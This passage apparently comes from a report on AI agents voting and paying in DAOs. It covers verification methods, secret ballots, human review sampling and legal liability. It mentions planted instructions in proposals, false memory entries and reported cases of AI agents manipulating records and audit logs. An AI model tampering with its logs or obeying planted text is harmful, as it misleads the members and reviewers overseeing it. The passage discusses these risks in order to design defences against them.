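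Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. A member could keep their preferences secret from the company that owns the model, while the company keeps its model secret from the member. On its own, this doesn't produce a proof that outsiders can check, and it is slow. Allen and colleagues report about five minutes per piece of text for a 7-billion-parameter model, or nearly 17 hours for the same 200-piece answer. The technique takes less computation when it is used to split an agent's signing key among several parties. A valid signature then shows that enough of them took part, but not that they had good reasons for signing.

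A DAO could avoid proving every vote by accepting results unless someone challenges them. The operator puts down a deposit, and a challenger runs the same model. If their results differ, a smart contract has them compare the middle of the calculation, then the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, until they reach a single step. This takes about 30 rounds for a calculation of a billion steps, and the contract can check the disputed step itself. The DAO could use its timelock as the challenge period. But at least one honest person has to rerun the model. Correctly working machines can also round numbers slightly differently.

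None of these methods shows that the vote served the member. If a member told an agent to oppose spending on consultants, meaning only marketing advisers, and the agent voted against the audit, the proof would still be valid. It would also be valid if the proposal contained a planted instruction or the agent's memory contained a false entry, because both are part of the input.

An operator could run the model 20 times, choose the answer it prefers and prove that that run was genuine. Allen and colleagues describe how to fix the model's randomness in advance with a public number. The DAO would also have to fix the exact inputs and allow only one run per proposal. The proof would then show whether the operator had cheated, but members would still need to compare the agent's votes with their own to find out whether it had interpreted their views correctly.

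Even the mathematical guarantees depend on cryptography that may need replacing. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi reports that the US government and several large technology companies have jointly called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. DAOs depend on digital signatures for both votes and payments, but it isn't yet clear what the move will require of them.

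### Private ballots and public checks

Anyone checking an agent's vote would want to see the vote, the mandate and the reasons. Members may not want to publish all this, because a mandate can reveal whom they distrust or what they plan to sell. Public votes also let a briber confirm that a member voted as agreed. Allen and colleagues say DAO votes are generally public, but some projects have begun to offer private voting, partly because of pressure and bribery.

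A zero-knowledge proof could show that an agent's secret ballot followed an approved mandate. The member would still want to know how the agent voted, and any record that convinces the member might also convince a briber. Preventing members from proving how they voted makes bribery harder, but it also makes it harder for them to show that their agent made a mistake.

Token-weighted votes are especially hard to keep secret. Suppose three wallets hold 100, 30 and 7 tokens, and the published result is 107 to 30. Anyone who knows the balances can work out how each wallet voted. With thousands of wallets, many more combinations of votes are possible, but a very large holder may still stand out. Allen and colleagues warn that simply adapting existing private voting systems to token weights can expose voters. The DAO could publish rounded totals, but that would make it harder for members to check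 the exact count.

The balance between secrecy and openness should depend on the agent's job. A personal agent's ballot can stay secret because the member it represents can inspect it privately. Community and executing agents use votes or money that belong to everyone, so members need to see what these agents do. Publishing an agent's reasons only after a vote closes would at least stop attackers from using them to influence that vote.

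Projects that advertise verifiable agents have not yet solved these problems. NEAR House of Stake and Stanford's OpenLab plan to study whether blockchain checks can keep agents within defined constraints and whether agents can take part without exposing private data.

### Human override

A veto works only if someone examines the agent's action in time. The DAO uses an agent because its members have too little attention to spare, so it needs to decide which actions people should review.

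Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a month, ten of them harmful. A reviewer takes five minutes to check a payment and always recognises a harmful one.

| Method | Payments reviewed | Time per month | Harmful payments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every payment | 1,000 | 83 hours | 10 |
| Random audit of 5% | 50 | 4 hours | 0.5 on average |
| Review the 50 most unusual | 50 | 4 hours | 0 to 10 |

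Reviewing everything takes about half of a full-time job, and it is unrealistic to expect a reviewer to make no mistakes. Xia and colleagues report that the code change related to Moonwell's loss passed an automated review, a human review and reportedly an outside audit. A reviewer who has just approved hundreds of harmless payments may well become less careful.

Random audits miss most errors, but they give a fair estimate of how often the agent makes them. In the example, one month's audit has a 40% chance of finding at least one harmful payment, and six months of audits have a 95% chance. If the DAO chooses the sample unpredictably after the agent has submitted its payments, an attacker can't avoid the audit by making a payment look ordinary.

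Escalating unusual cases can find many more harmful payments in the same time if those payments are distinctive, such as by having a new recipient or a large amount, but it finds none that look like all the others. The calculation that a personal agent uses to decide when to ask its member applies here too. However, an agent that has misunderstood its mandate may confidently classify a harmful payment as routine, so fixed rules outside the agent should also select cases to escalate.

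For most DAOs, the best arrangement is probably to review unusual payments and a random sample of the rest. Reviewing 50 of each would take about 8.3 hours a month and cost $833 at $100 an hour. Paying reviewers is more dependable than relying on volunteers. The DAO could test its reviewers by adding a few harmful requests that the contract would never execute.

A DAO also needs a rule for when nobody responds to an agent's proposal. If payments proceed unless someone vetoes them, an inattentive council offers no protection, but if they need approval, an honest firm might wait weeks for its money. A reasonable compromise is to let small payments proceed and hold large ones for approval. Changes that could put the whole treasury at risk should always require a person's approval.

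Reviewers need records that the agent can't alter. The blockchain reliably records payments, but the agent's reasons and the documents it read are usually stored elsewhere. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions recent reports of AI agents manipulating records and audit logs. A separate program should therefore save the agent's inputs and outputs as they occur, and the agent should not have permission to edit the saved copies.

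### Who answers in law

An AI agent isn't a legal person under US law, so anyone it harms has to find a responsible human or organisation to sue. If the DAO hasn't registered as a legal entity, that could include its members, because people who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without intending to. Each partner may then be personally liable for the partnership's debts.

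In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California allowed a claim based on this theory to proceed against holders of governance tokens. A hacker had stolen users' money after deceiving a developer with a phishing message. If planted text deceived an executing agent, its DAO could face a similar claim. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another federal court in California let claims proceed against three investment firms because the complaint plausibly alleged that they helped run the DAO. It dismissed the claim against a fourth firm. Both rulings came at an early stage and decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a partnership.

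Using an agent to vote might increase a token holder's legal risk. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022, it defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. The regulator won in 2023, but nobody defended the DAO in court, so the case is a weak test of that definition. If other courts adopted the definition, an agent that voted on every proposal could make a passive token holder a member who shares responsibility for the DAO's actions.

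Delegates and developers could also face claims. A delegate who ignored repeated warnings about an agent might be negligent, and a developer might be liable for a defective product. Xia and colleagues say that responsibility remains unclear along the chain from model developer to operator to DAO. They describe the legal scholar Baeyaert's argument that humans should keep ultimate liability, through existing rules on products and on responsibility for those who act on someone's behalf.

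A DAO and a supplier may disagree about whether the DAO's agent had the authority to sign a contract. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, explains that Delaware law binds a company to its agent's contract only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the company's own documents, while apparent authority depends on what the company has led the other side to believe. Suppose a DAO limits its agent to $10,000 a day but lists it on its website as the purchasing manager. An audit firm that signs a $200,000 contract with the agent could argue that the DAO must honour it. The DAO should therefore publish the agent's limits where suppliers will see them.

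Some states let DAOs protect their members by becoming legal entities. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021, and since 2024 it has offered another form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. Creditors can then normally claim the DAO's assets but not its members' savings, although members remain responsible for their own wrongdoing. Xia and colleagues consider it unresolved whether structures such as Wyoming's can include AI agents as members.

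Delaware is considering a legal form called an artificial intelligence company, which an AI would manage. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need the support of three-fifths of all members of each house. According to Fasken, as of 30 November 2026 the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

The company would need no directors or employees. Its one member, a person or another company, would supply its capital and generally not be liable for its debts. State officials would decide which companies could join a 30-month trial. The AI would have to check each action against limits encoded in advance and keep a log. Members could lose their liability protection if they failed to provide enough capital or used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's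 plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) adds another exception, for activities that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose.

Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, a legal technology company, argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity would give people a defined party to hold responsible and seek damages from. Frank Burns, a state legislator, says in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) that the liability protection would encourage the use of riskier models. Fasken also reports the objection that an AI, unlike a human manager, has no fear of dismissal, disgrace or prison to make it behave.

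Burns's objection is the more serious one for a DAO, because the DAO could put its riskiest agent in such a company and lose only the money it had invested. Anyone the agent harmed could usually recover only what the company owned. A company with $100,000, the amount given by the exposure formula, could cover the spending in that example but not a loss like Moonwell's $1.78 million. The DAO would probably need its own legal entity to act as the company's single member, and the arrangement wouldn't protect the DAO's members from claims over its other decisions.
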